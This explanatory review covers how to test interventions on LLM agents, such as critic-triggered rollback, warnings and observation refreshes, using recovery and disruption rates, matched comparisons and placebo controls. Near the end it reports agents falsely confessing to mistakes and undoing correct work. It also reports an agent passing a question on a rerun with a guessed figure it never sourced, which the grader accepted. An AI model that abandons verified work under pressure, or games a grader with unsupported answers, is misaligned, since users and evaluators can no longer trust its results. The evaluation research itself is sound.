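The team varied the threshold for Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, using calibrated rollback, to find out whether a better trigger would have helped. Thresholds of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 gave success rates of 51%, 43%, 51%, 54%, 52% and 48%, all below the 57% baseline. The sweep is otherwise hard to interpret, because the strictest threshold should interrupt least but had one of the larger losses. The 0.6 setting also scored 51% here and 54.7% in the main results, although the configuration appears to be the same. With that much variation between two measurements of one setting, it is unsafe to call 0.7 the best threshold.

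The same discrepancy affects a more important comparison, between the critic and random rollback. Rolling back at random, at the critic's own rate, gave 49.0%. Vasudev and colleagues compare this with 51.0% for the critic and conclude that the critic's choice of when to roll back adds little. If the critic's figure were 54.7%, its advantage would be almost 6 points, slightly more than the study could reliably detect. Random rollback on 20% and 50% of steps gave 48.3% and 41.7%, so frequent interruption seems to be harmful in itself.

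The effect of the message's wording varied by agent. Removing the generic warning text while keeping the rest of the intervention changed success by 1 to 3 points in either direction, which is within the noise. In another test, the agent's own model replaced the generic warning with a message suited to the situation. Success rose from 49.7% to 54.0% for Qwen-3-8B, still below its baseline, but fell from 36.7% to 24.7% for MiniMax-M2.1. The drop for MiniMax-M2.1 is large enough to take seriously, so more elaborate advice can evidently make an oversensitive agent worse.

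The team expected r to be close to zero in the single-attempt patch-writing test described earlier, because a model that can't see the result of its first attempt can't adapt to it. But a fresh attempt can succeed by luck, so r may not be zero. MiniMax-M2.1 solved none of the tasks under any condition, so it had no successes to disrupt.

### Perfect detection and best-of-two selection

The team also calculated the possible gain from a perfect critic, which would trigger rollback only in runs that were going to fail. It would cause no disruptions, so the gain would equal the number of recoveries. On HotPotQA that comes to 7.7 points for Qwen-3-8B, 4.7 for GLM-4.7 and 4.0 for MiniMax-M2.1. These are ceilings for this form of rollback with these agents. An intervention that gave the agent something it lacked, such as a missing password, could have a much higher ceiling.

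The alternative that Vasudev and colleagues recommend is best-of-two selection, in which the agent makes two complete attempts without interruption and a judge picks one. Since nobody interferes with either attempt, a good run can't be knocked off course. A perfect judge succeeds whenever at least one attempt does, and this would have added 11.0 points for Qwen-3-8B, 6.7 for GLM-4.7 and 11.0 for MiniMax-M2.1. (In the text the team gives the range as 11 to 17 points, which their tabulated results don't support.)

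Choosing the better attempt is difficult for a real judge, and the choice only matters on contested tasks, where one attempt succeeds and the other fails. The team had the critic choose the attempt with the lower predicted risk of failure. It chose correctly on seven of 11 contested tasks for GLM-4.7, which raised success by 1.5 points, and on two of eight for Qwen-3-8B, which lowered success by 2.6 points. The team calls these results preliminary and estimates that a proper test needs at least 50 contested tasks.

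Selection is therefore most attractive where results are easy to check, such as when a coding agent's patch must pass a set of tests. It requires a second full run on every task, and both attempts must be possible without consequences. This rules out selection for an agent that issues refunds, because it can't issue two and then choose between them.

### The recommendations

Vasudev and colleagues turn their findings into three rules for deployment.

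The study's main rule is to run a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks under matched conditions and deploy only if p exceeds p* by a safety margin. The study doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

The researchers also advise against intervening before step 2, and estimate that this recovers 2 to 3 points. The rule protects early answers whether they are right or wrong. In both recoveries they describe in detail, including the question about solo albums, an early intervention overturned an immediate wrong answer. The rule is therefore likely to lower r as well as d, so a team adopting it should include it in the pilot.

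The last rule is to prefer selection when d is greater than r, because intervention can then help only if the agent fails more than half the time. In the ALFWorld pilot, d was more than four times r, so this rule favors selection, yet the intervention passed the main rule. The two rules are compatible if a team reads the last one as advice to consider selection first, but the study has no ALFWorld results for selection to show which was better.

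The team lists three limitations. The interventions were deliberately simple, all three agents used the same harness, and nobody has tested whether rates from one kind of task hold for another, though the team expects they often won't.

### Rates that disagree with the results

The study reports two sets of recovery and disruption rates, and a reader who wants to reuse them has to choose one. The pooled counts for HotPotQA and GAIA contradict the main results for all three agents. GLM-4.7's counts imply the spurious 14-point gain noted earlier. Qwen-3-8B's 66 recoveries from 387 failures and 31 disruptions from 142 successes imply a gain of about 7 points, but its success rate fell in every variant. MiniMax-M2.1's 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions imply almost no change, but its success rate fell by at least 25 points.

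With the pooled rates, the decision rule's break-even failure rate is about 37% for GLM-4.7 and 56% for Qwen-3-8B. Both agents failed more often than that on GAIA, at 66% and 81%, so the rule would have approved interventions that lowered their scores. The 74% threshold that the team cites for GLM-4.7 on ALFWorld follows from MiniMax-M2.1's pooled rates, not GLM-4.7's.

The statement that MiniMax-M2.1 suffers 7.3 disruptions for every recovery doesn't follow from the pooled data either. The counts give a ratio of about 1 to 1, and the rates, 35% and 12%, a ratio of about 3 to 1. It does roughly fit HotPotQA alone. The perfect-detection ceilings there give the number of recoveries, and the change in success rate then gives the number of disruptions. For calibrated rollback, averaging three repeats, the results are:

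| Agent | Recoveries per 100 runs | Disruptions per 100 runs | r | d | Break-even p* | Actual failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 7.7 | 10.0 | 18% | 18% | 50% | 43% |
| GLM-4.7 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 16% | 9% | 36% | 30% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 4.0 | 30.0 | 11% | 47% | 81% | 36% |

MiniMax-M2.1's ratio is 7.5 to 1 by this calculation. The reconstructed rates are safer to use because they match the success rates by construction, but they cover only one benchmark and one variant.

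The large harms don't depend on this accounting, because they are visible in the plain success rates. On HotPotQA, MiniMax-M2.1's worst baseline repeat scored 61% and its best repeat with interventions scored 42%. On GAIA, the corresponding figures were 43% and 27%. A pilot would almost certainly have detected a problem of this size. At the reconstructed rates, 50 HotPotQA questions would produce about 15 disruptions and two recoveries on average. The study is much less convincing about small gains, which were close to or below the smallest effect that even its full evaluation could detect.

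### Replies and follow-up work

The study seems to have had no revised version and little direct criticism. The preprint, also titled *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention*, has a discussion page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, with a comment summarising the paper and some automated messages. The September 2026 review *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* cites the February version. It accepts that the paired design can estimate net effects under the conditions tested, and adds that the critic's AUROC and the agents' success rates come from different sets of cases, so one can't explain the other.

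Two studies covered in that review suggest that better interventions can succeed where the generic warning and rollback failed. In the first, coding agents solved 66.6% of tasks on their own and 71.8% when a detector triggered a restart that kept the agent's edits. The 95% interval for the gain is 2.8 to 7.6 points. With restarts from scratch, they solved 66.8%. The baseline failure rate was about 33%, in the range where Vasudev and colleagues found only harm or no effect. The second study tested agents whose tools had failed silently. Adding a list of recovery tools to a warning raised completed runs from 30 to 43 out of 114. Moving the warnings to different steps made almost no difference (33 completed with the detector's timing, 32 with the altered timing).

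In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) cite the preprint and challenge the idea that the detector is secondary. They replayed ALFWorld runs to a chosen point and tried several actions from there, including carrying on, handing over to an expert and quitting. Where the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best at 46% of points and quitting at 48%, so a high risk score was little help in choosing between them. They then trained the same kind of predictor on how well the handover turned out instead of on whether the agent would fail. Its average shortfall from the best available action dropped from 0.51 to 0.09. In a live test on 300 new tasks, with a stronger model taking over, a controller trained on such outcomes succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 37% for one triggered by predicted failure, and handed over less often.

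Newer agents still abandon correct work when someone tells them it is wrong. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested GPT-5.6-Sol and MiniMax-M3, a successor to MiniMax-M2.1, which did worst here, by falsely accusing them of mistakes. A rule requiring the agent to find new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work cut the severity of false confessions by about 57%. A separate safeguard, which blocked irreversible actions when the recent record already showed signs of a false confession, cut two measures of the resulting damage by about 74%. Both safeguards limit what the agent does in response to an accusation, and most of MiniMax-M2.1's losses also seem to have arisen at that stage.

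## What a matched comparison must hold fixed

Agents correct many of their errors unaided, so a team that runs them only with a warning will credit the warning with recoveries that would have happened anyway. Runs with and without the warning also have to match in every other respect, because a difference in the step limit or the grader can look like an effect of the warning.

### Errors that agents correct themselves

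Duan and colleagues identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs, and the agents corrected 725 of them (52%) unaided. On desktop and browser tasks, the share was 45.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 65.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team that attached a useless warning to every error would therefore measure a "recovery rate" of about 46% for the older model and 66% for the newer one, and might conclude that the warning works better on newer models.

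Most of these corrections take only a few steps (though one took 78), so a harness that inspects the record every five steps will often give advice after the agent has fixed the problem. Nanda and colleagues noticed this in the system at Meta, where some guidance arrived late and was redundant.

The 52% doesn't estimate how many failing runs would have succeeded unaided, because an agent can correct an error and still fail the task. Agents that corrected every error in a run completed the task 60.0% of the time. Those that corrected only some completed it 18.0% of the time, no better than those that corrected none (20.6%). Duan and colleagues also ran no interventions, so their figures show how much recovery to expect without one, but not how much one would add.

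### Recovery rates without a comparison

The recovery rate of about 91% at Meta comes entirely from runs in which the system intervened. The language model that judged recovery had access to the guidance in the record. When Nanda and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand, its precision was 85.71%, so about one in seven of the runs it counted as recovered had not recovered.

The team also ran two controlled comparisons, and both found much smaller effects. In the 15-day split of live traffic, 5.07% of tool calls failed with the system on and 5.29% with it off. Engineers also stepped in 4.2% less often with it on. These averages understate the effect on the runs that received guidance, because the detector finds misbehaviour in only about 30% of runs and the rest get no guidance. In the other comparison, the detector inspected both groups of runs, but only one group received guidance.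 It flagged misbehaviour in 15.14% of its checks on the guided runs and 18.61% on the others, a relative reduction of about 19%. These figures can't correct the 91%, because they measure different things, but unlike the 91% they show what the system changed.

Both a controlled and an uncontrolled recovery rate are available for one system. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that watches an agent for loops, stalls and unsupported reasoning, and responds with advice drawn from earlier recoveries. By the software's own checks, the agent recovered from 81.7% of 939 detected failures. Those failures include malformed actions, which the agent only has to rewrite. The recovery rate was 64.0% for loops and stalls and 70.2% for reasoning problems.

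The team then saved the agent's state at 200 points where Sentry was about to give advice, and continued each run twice, once with the advice and once without. The agent recovered in 121 cases with it (60.5%) and 67 without it (33.5%). In 55 cases it recovered both ways, so nearly half of the 121 recoveries didn't depend on the advice. The final score was higher with the advice in 74 pairs, the same in 101 and lower in 25. The recovery rate from treated runs alone would not have shown that the score was lower with the advice in those 25 pairs.

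Ji and colleagues also tested their own version of Meta's system, with the small model Qwen3.5-9B as both agent and detector. The system raised the average score on two benchmarks and lowered it on two. On one web-navigation benchmark it intervened in only six of 100 tasks, but on those six the agent completed an average of 84 percentage points less of the task than it did unaided. Meta used stronger models, so this isn't a fair test of the original, but it does show how much harm a few interventions can do in runs that were going well.

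### What two success rates leave open

As the GPT-4 arithmetic example showed, two success rates determine the net effect but not the recovery and disruption rates. They do limit both, though sometimes only to a wide range. Suppose a team kept only the totals from the HotPotQA example, 58 successes in 100 tasks without the intervention and 54 with it. Let B be the unknown number of disruptions.

With the intervention, 46 of the 100 tasks fail. If B of these are disruptions, the other 46 − B fail both ways. Without the intervention, 42 tasks fail, so the number of recoveries is 42 − (46 − B), or B − 4. Neither the number of recoveries nor the number of tasks that fail both ways can be negative, so B lies between 4 and 46. The same totals could therefore come from four disruptions and no recoveries, or from 46 disruptions and 42 recoveries, which would change the outcome of 88 tasks. The real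 pairs had 11 disruptions and seven recoveries.

In general, if s₀ is the success rate without the intervention and s₁ the rate with it,

max(0, s₀ − s₁) ≤ share of tasks disrupted ≤ min(s₀, 1 − s₁)

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived the equivalent limits for recoveries and showed that they are sharp, meaning nobody can narrow them without more data or stronger assumptions. In the example, d could be anything from 7% to 79%, and r anything from 0 to 100%.

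If the intervention can never spoil a run, an assumption Tian and Pearl call monotonicity, the share of recoveries is exactly s₁ − s₀. A pilot can't start from this assumption, because its purpose is to find out how often the intervention does harm. Here, the fall from 58 to 54 also contradicts it.

Information about the tasks can narrow the limits more safely. *What's the Harm?* (2022) develops this approach for treatments in general and points out that a change with no average effect can still harm many of the people it affects. Suppose 50 of the 100 tasks are easy and 50 are hard. On the easy tasks, successes fall from 48 to 46, so there are at least 2 disruptions. There are at most 4, because only 4 easy runs fail with the intervention. On the hard tasks, successes fall from 10 to 8, so there are between 2 and 10 disruptions. The limits for all 100 tasks are now 4 and 14, instead of 4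 and 46.

### Three ways to set up the comparison

The simplest design uses different tasks in each condition. The team randomly turns the intervention on for some incoming tasks and off for others, then compares the success rates. This is often the only option in a live service, since an agent can't issue the same refund twice. It captures all the intervention's effects over a whole run, including how users react. But each task runs in only one condition, so the team can estimate the net effect but can set only wide limits on r and d. One group may also get harder tasks by chance, and the team needs more tasks to average this out.

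A team can get the full table of paired outcomes by running each task twice from the start, first with the intervention off and then with it on, and resetting the environment before each run. Vasudev and colleagues used this design, which also captures the effects of repeated interventions, such as the cascades on HotPotQA. However, the two runs can diverge before the intervention happens. If the agent opens the right file at step 2 in one run and the wrong file in the other, and the first warning comes at step 6, the table may record a recovery or disruption that the warning didn't cause.

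Shared-state branching avoids that problem by splitting a single run:

1. The agent works until it reaches the point where the harness would intervene.
2. The harness saves the state of the environment, the record of the run and the remaining budget.
3. The agent continues to the end without the intervention.
4. The harness restores the saved state and intervenes, and the agent again continues to the end.

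Some environments can't save their state directly, but the harness can often rebuild it. *When to Forget* (2026), a study of what to do with failed attempts in an agent's record, restores each saved point by repeating the logged tool calls, so the model doesn't have to generate the earlier steps again. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) similarly reuses the logged steps of search agents. It removes one document from a list of ten search results and lets the agent continue, so any later difference can't be due to earlier steps. Replay only works if the tools return the same results each time, and a live search engine may not.

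The team also has to choose the branching point by a rule that the deployed system could follow. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted web agents 60% of the way through their original runs. That is a sensible way to compare tasks of different lengths, but a live harness doesn't know how long a run will be. The two conditions also need the same information. In this study, the interruption contained instructions that the agent needed, and the uninterrupted run was graded on those instructions without ever receiving them. With Claude Opus 4.5, 70 of 165 tasks succeeded only with the interruption and one succeeded only without it. These counts measure how well the agent uses new instructions, which was the aim of the study, but they don't show that interrupting an agent is harmless.

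Branching isolates one decision, but a deployed system may make several in a run. Ji and colleagues allowed no further interventions in either branch of their 200 pairs, but in normal use on WebShop, a simulated online shop, Sentry intervened 227 times across 93 tasks. The effects of several interventions don't simply add up. If a warning uses up four of an agent's 15 steps, one warning may be harmless, but three may leave too few steps to finish. A later intervention could also repair the damage from an earlier one.

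The saved points also come only from runs in which the detector fired. The resulting rates describe those runs, not all tasks, so a team can't put them directly into the break-even formula. Branching is therefore better for testing whether an intervention helps at the moment it happens, while the decision to deploy the system is better based on pairs of complete runs.

### What has to match

| Keep the same | What can go wrong otherwise |
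|---|---|
| Model version and settings | The provider updates the model after the baseline runs. |
| Prompt | Only the intervention runs include an instruction to expect warnings, and the instruction makes the agent more cautious. |
| Tools | The agent gets a search tool only when the harness intervenes, and the team credits the wording of the warning. |
| Environment state | The baseline run books the last seat on a flight, so the second run can't. |
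| Step and token limits | Steps spent responding to warnings don't count, so runs with the intervention last longer. |
| Grader | A model grades the runs, sees the warnings in the record and marks those runs more harshly. |
| Time of running | A website is down for an hour while the team runs one condition. |

Changing the model can affect results as much as adding an intervention. On Meta's traffic, Nanda and colleagues found that agents failed to follow instructions in 18.69% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 13.19% with Claude Opus 4.5, while infinite loops were more frequent with Opus (3.59%, up from 2.18% with Sonnet). If a team switched models between the two halves of a pilot, both changes would look like effects of the intervention.

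The simplest protection against changes over time is to alternate the conditions task by task, instead of finishing all the baseline runs first. The live test at Meta had similar protection because both groups ran over the same 15 days.

Memory that carries over from one task to the next is easier to overlook. Sentry stores a lesson after each recovery it verifies, so the result of a run depends partly on which tasks came before it. On WebShop, Ji and colleagues measured an average reward of 0.468 with this memory and 0.295 without it. They repeated the whole set of tasks five times in different orders, which averages out the effect of any one order. A short pilot of such a system would mostly measure how it performs with little in memory.

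Some differences between the runs are part of the intervention and should stay. If the team plans to deploy a warning together with a new tool, the runs with the intervention should have both and the baseline should have neither. The result then applies to the warning and tool together, and the team can't say which one worked.

### The refresh experiment

Xiao and colleagues used branching to study when it helps to refresh an agent's observation. Their agent, running on Qwen3-14B, attempted household tasks in ALFWorld. It always chose the most likely next word, so that continuing twice from the same state would give the same result. A quarter of the way through each task, the harness showed the agent either the correct observation or the one from two actions earlier. The run then split, with a refresh in one branch and none in the other. The team checked that both branches had identical histories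 up to the split.

These are the results for 106 tasks:

| Observation | Recoveries | Disruptions | Net effect in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 6 | −3.8 (−9.4 to 0.9) |
| Out of date | 17 | 10 | +6.6 (−2.8 to 16.0) |

Refreshing seems to help more when the observation is out of date, as expected, but the evidence is not strong. The difference between the two net effects was 10.4 points, with an interval from 0.0 to 20.8. In a second set of 100 tasks, it was 4.0 points, with an interval from −5.0 to 14.0.

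In the paired counts, giving the agent the right information spoiled 10 runs even when it had the wrong information. With correct observations, the agent completed 93 of the 106 tasks unaided. The intervention recovered 2 of the 13 failures (15%) and disrupted 6 of the 93 successes (6.5%). Although the recovery rate was more than twice the disruption rate, more runs were disrupted than recovered because there were about seven times as many successes as failures.

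Xiao and colleagues restrict some analyses to the 93 tasks that the agent completed without intervention. With correct observations, every baseline run on these tasks succeeds, so a refresh can lower the success rate but not raise it. The measured loss was 6.5 points, compared with 3.8 for all 106 tasks. Filtering tasks by their baseline result can produce a finding like this by accident. The team recognises the problem and also reports results for the full set.

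Timing also affected the result. On the same 93 tasks with out-of-date observations, refreshing immediately gained a net seven runs, while refreshing one action later gained a net 11 (15 recoveries minus four disruptions).

To find out why refreshing helped, the team compared it with two alternatives on a separate set of 67 tasks. In one, the harness carried out the same "look" action but hid the result from the agent. In the other, it asked the agent to reconsider its plan without looking. With outdated observations and a four-action delay, the full refresh raised success by 13.4 points, the hidden-result version by 10.4 and replanning by 1.5. The full refresh rescued ten runs, and the hidden-result version rescued eight of those.

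Most of the benefit, then, didn't require the new observation. On the 65 tasks where both versions ran, the full refresh did better by 3.1 points, with an interval from −4.6 to 10.8, so the experiment doesn't establish that the new information helped. It also doesn't show what did help. The extra action lengthens the record, which may be enough to change what the agent does next. That change can also do harm. When the observation was already correct and the harness acted immediately, all three interventions lowered success, by 9.0, 6.0 and 14.9 points.

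The team then used the paired outcomes from the 93 tasks to train a rule that decides when to refresh, and tested it on 75 new tasks. Each task was run four times, with an observation that was correct, one action old, two actions old or missing. The rule refreshed in 49 of the 300 runs, but never when the observation was correct, so success in that condition stayed at 81.3%. With observations two actions old, success rose from 60.0% to 69.3%, with nine recoveries and two disruptions. The other two conditions had one recovery each and no disruptions.

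Overall, the rule gained a net nine runs, or 3 points, and seven of the nine came from one of the four conditions. The average gain would be smaller in a system where observations are usually correct. Branching at only a single decision is less of a limitation here, because the rule allows at most one refresh per run.

### Placebo interventions

Hiding the result of the "look" action is an example of a placebo, which keeps the form of an intervention but removes the part that is supposed to work. Placebos are useful because an intervention usually does several things at once. For example, a warning contains advice, but it also adds text to the record, makes the agent pause and often leads to extra computation.

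In *RIPPLE*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of advice from these other effects. They trained a coding agent to notice when it was going wrong, write a short critique of its own work and act on it. They then returned the agent to saved points in its runs and changed only the critique, keeping the model, the earlier record, the code, the remaining budget and the random seed the same.

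| Critique | Recovery within eight turns | Regressions (passing tests that then fail) |
|---|---|---|
| Full critique | 62.9% | 2.4% |
| No critique | 39.8% | 6.8% |
| Generic text of the same length and style | 42.0% | 6.1% |
| Fluent critique with the wrong correction | 25.6% | 18.9% |
| Correction only, without the evidence | 55.4% | 4.1% |
| Evidence only, without the correction | 44.7% | 5.7% |
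| Full critique, five turns late | 46.0% | 8.5% |

The full critique raised recovery by 23.1 points over no critique. Generic text accounted for only 2.2 of those points, so nearly all of the benefit came from the critique's specific content. The correction mattered more than the evidence for it, and delaying the critique removed most of the gain. Confident advice in the wrong direction was much worse than no advice, which is a reason to test a system with the advice it will produce in use rather than advice written by experts.

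Recovery here means the agent repaired more tests than it broke, even if it did not solve the whole task. The agent had learned to write and use these critiques during training, so removing them may have hurt it more than it would hurt an agent trained without them.

If an intervention makes an agent use more computation, the study needs a control in which the original agent gets the same extra computation. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult software problems, the trained agent solved 57.3% of tasks and the original agent 50.8%, but the trained agent used 17% more tokens. Xu and colleagues gave the original agent roughly the same number of extra tokens. It solved 51.7% when it used them for a longer run and 53.2% when it divided its tokens between two attempts. More computation could therefore explain about 2.4 points of the 6.5-point difference. Asking the original agent to reflect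 at regular intervals raised its score to 52.6%, as it solved another 6.6% of all tasks but failed 4.8% that it had solved without reflection.

For retries, the natural placebo is another attempt without feedback. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) tested several kinds of feedback on small models that repair their own programs. None did better than generating new programs blindly with the same output budget.

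A good placebo closely matches what it replaces, including in length. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examined why small models repeat a tool call that they have just seen fail. When the study replaced a short neutral message with one as long as the error message, about a seventh of the effect that had seemed to come from the error's meaning disappeared. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) kept the real feedback's template and amount of history but shuffled which results belonged to which inputs, so the model received plausible feedback of the right size that didn't match its work.

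A pilot with a placebo still needs the ordinary baseline, because the decision to deploy depends on how the agent performs today. If a generic message works as well as tailored advice, the team may still want to deploy the message and save the cost of generating the advice.

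## How chance alone produces recoveries and disruptions

If a team runs its baseline agent twice on the same 100 tasks with nothing changed, some outcomes will differ, and a pilot would count these differences as recoveries and disruptions. The same chance differences occur in every pilot of an agent whose behavior varies between runs, so the team can't tell from the counts alone which changes the intervention caused.

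### An intervention that does nothing

Let aᵢ be the probability that the agent succeeds on task i in any one run, and suppose the intervention leaves it unchanged. If the two runs in a matched pair are independent, the baseline run fails and the other succeeds with probability (1 − aᵢ)·aᵢ. The reverse happens with probability aᵢ·(1 − aᵢ), which is the same number. Averaged over tasks, the expected share of recoveries and the expected share of disruptions are therefore both

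c = mean of aᵢ(1 − aᵢ)

In terms of expected counts, the recovery and disruption rates are then

r = c/p and d = c/(1 − p)

so d/r = p/(1 − p), and the break-even failure rate d/(r + d) works out to p. The size of c cancels out of both results. However erratic the agent is, an intervention with no effect has its break-even point exactly at the agent's own failure rate.

The value of c determines how many outcomes change. This value is zero if each task always succeeds or always fails, and largest if all tasks are equally hard. Adding the two rates gives r + d = c/(p(1 − p)), the share of all variation in outcomes that comes from differences between runs of the same task.

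For example, suppose the agent succeeds 90% of the time on half of 100 tasks and 10% of the time on the other half. The expected counts are:

| Tasks | Baseline failures | Recoveries | Baseline successes | Disruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy (90%) | 5 | 4.5 | 45 | 4.5 |
| 50 hard (10%) | 45 | 4.5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| All 100 | 50 | 9 | 50 | 9 |

Both r and d are 18%, and p* is 50%. A useless intervention appears to have rescued nine runs and ruined nine others.

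Even if an intervention has no effect, the numbers of recoveries and disruptions in a single pilot will rarely be equal. With 50 tasks like these, recoveries outnumber disruptions a little over 40% of the time, so a team that deploys whenever p is above p* will deploy a useless intervention that often.

The team may also be misled if it applies the pilot's rates to harder tasks. At a failure rate of 70%, the formula for the net effect predicts a gain of 0.36 × (0.70 − 0.50), or about 7 percentage points, from an intervention that does nothing. This prediction is wrong because it holds r and d fixed, while rates that come from chance change with p.

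Vasudev and colleagues' advice to prefer selection when d is greater than r has a similar problem. For a useless intervention, d is greater than r whenever the agent fails more than half the time, so d may be greater than r only because the tasks are hard.

### What chance predicts for the published pilot

When most baseline runs fail, an intervention that does nothing will have a higher disruption rate (d) than recovery rate (r). In the ALFWorld pilot, 89% of baseline runs failed, so chance alone would produce a d/r of about 8 (0.893/0.107). There were roughly eight failures for every success, so the same number of chance changes in each direction would be a small share of the failures and a large share of the successes. The observed disruption rate (56%) was nearly five times the recovery rate (12%), which could be mistaken for a sign of harm. That ratio is lower than chance predicts, which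 means recoveries outnumbered disruptions.

The 56%, taken alone, could arise without any harm. Suppose the agent has a 44% chance of success on 12 of the 50 tasks and no chance on the other 38. It then succeeds in about 11% of runs, and 56% of its successes turn into failures when it repeats those tasks.

The apparent benefit could also be due to chance. The pilot's percentages are consistent with 16 recoveries and nine disruptions. If the intervention had no effect, each of those 25 changes was equally likely to be a recovery or a disruption, and at least 16 would be recoveries about 11% of the time. The study reports no identical-arm comparison, but comparing its repeated baseline runs with one another would provide one.

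For HotPotQA, the study contains a rough estimate of c. A perfect judge choosing between two attempts beats a single attempt only where the first fails and the second succeeds. If both attempts are baseline runs, which the study doesn't state, the gain from perfect best-of-two selection is therefore c. These are the figures per 100 runs, with the recoveries and disruptions reconstructed earlier for calibrated rollback:

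| Agent | Expected by chance in each direction | Recoveries | Disruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 11.0 | 7.7 | 10.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 6.7 | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 11.0 | 4.0 | 30.0 |

Chance could account for every recovery and disruption of Qwen-3-8B and GLM-4.7. The study's separate analysis of contested tasks implies that chance would produce fewer changes for Qwen-3-8B, about 5 recoveries and 5 disruptions, but these would still make up at least half of its changes. MiniMax-M2.1 had nearly three times as many disruptions as chance predicts and fewer than half as many recoveries, which still supports the conclusion that rollback harmed it.

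### How much identical runs differ

A trivial difference early in a run can change the result. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of one model on a bug in the web framework Django. The model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the model searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

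The team ran 12 configurations of coding agents ten times each on 500 tasks. Within a configuration, the best and worst success rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Results on individual tasks varied much more than these differences show, because gains on some tasks offset losses on others. One agent, built on the model DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run. Over five runs, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, so it solved about 37% of tasks in some runs and failed them in others.

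In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) compared the changes in outcome that arise by chance with those that follow a switch of coding harness. They ran seven models in three harnesses and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On 45 hard tasks, an unchanged rerun altered 13% of outcomes at the median, and so did switching harness. The tasks that only one harness solved in the first run were not the ones that it alone solved in the second. A team that treated the switch as an intervention would have counted several recoveries and disruptions, most of which chance could have produced. Larger effects could still be distinguished from chance. With one model, the harness OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two on a separate set of 445 tasks.

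This noise comes from tasks that an agent solves on some runs but not others. Nguyen (2026) reran an unchanged agent on 128 coding tasks in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, and its success rate moved by 1.17 points. Over eight runs, the agent never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved ten, so the other 35 produced all the variation. A pilot of tasks near the limit of the agent's ability will have many more chance recoveries and disruptions than a pilot of very easy and very hard tasks.

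Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined several collections of repeated runs and found both successes and failures in 22% to 41% of the model-and-task combinations. In four sets of non-coding tasks, the range was 29% to 41%. These percentages depend on how many times each task is run. If an agent solves a task 90% of the time, both outcomes appear in 18% of pairs of runs but in 65% of sets of ten. An agent that solves a task in every pilot run may therefore still fail it when given more runs.

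Two studies estimate how much of the variation in outcomes is due to chance. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, analysed at least four runs by each of two Llama models on 522 software issues. They attribute 53% of the variation to the difficulty of the issue, 42% to differences between runs, and 4.6% to particular models being better at particular issues. The models are old and the data come from one harness, so newer agents may vary less between runs. In one collection covering 17 models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that about 70% of the variation was between combinations of model and task, which leaves about 30% between runs.

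For a useless intervention, r + d equals the share of variation between runs, so these figures can serve as a rough yardstick. At the ALFWorld pilot's failure rate, they imply a d of 27% to 38% and an r of 3% to 4%. Both observed rates were higher. Rollback may have changed outcomes in both directions, or this agent may have been more erratic on household tasks. The observed d is also based on only about 16 baseline successes.

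Results can vary a lot even when every run counts as a success. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and scored the programs by how well they ranked late flights above punctual ones (AUROC, described earlier). They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. Among the runs that followed the task's rules, the typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, larger than the gap of 0.0095 between the best and worst pairing averages. When they compared pairings that shared a model, using three runs of each, the weaker pairing scored higher in 28% to 44% of the possible comparisons.

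Graders can also add noise. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a language model graded the same recorded runs three times. Across the three gradings, the success rate had a standard deviation of 0.95 points for one agent and 0.79 for another, similar to the variation when the agents repeated the tasks (1.21 and 0.70). A pilot graded by a model can therefore record a recovery even when the agent's work was equally good both times.

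### Reruns that look like repairs

*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to the ALFWorld pilot. The study ran three multi-agent LLM systems on 200 web tasks, and 536 of the 600 runs failed (89%, the same rate as in the pilot). The researchers then repeated 54 of the successful runs three times each under the same settings. Of these 162 repeats, 85 failed, a disruption rate of 52% without any intervention.

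The recoveries fit the no-effect prediction less well. By chance alone, one rerun of all 600 tasks would produce about 34 disruptions and 34 recoveries, but up to three reruns of every failure produced only 37 recoveries in total. Conditions may have worsened slightly between the original runs and the reruns. In one of the team's replays, for example, a Wikipedia request that had originally worked failed because of a limit on the number of requests.

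The main purpose of the study was to find out whether methods for repairing failed runs do better than simply trying again. The results for the 536 failures were:

| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rerun | 3 | 6.90% |
| Self-reflection on the failed answer | 3 | 4.29% |
| Advice from a separate critic | 3 | 3.73% |
| Intervention at the last step | 1 | 1.31% |
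| Intervention at a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Targeted intervention at a suspicious step | 1 | 20.15% |

Self-reflection and the critic both did worse than the plain rerun in all three systems. None of those differences was statistically significant, but there is no sign that either intervention helped. Without the plain rerun, a team could have credited self-reflection with repairing 4.29% of failures.

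The agents failed a question about how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023, then passed it on a rerun, although they never found the weather records. On the rerun they answered 30% and admitted that this was based on general historical patterns, but the grader accepted it.

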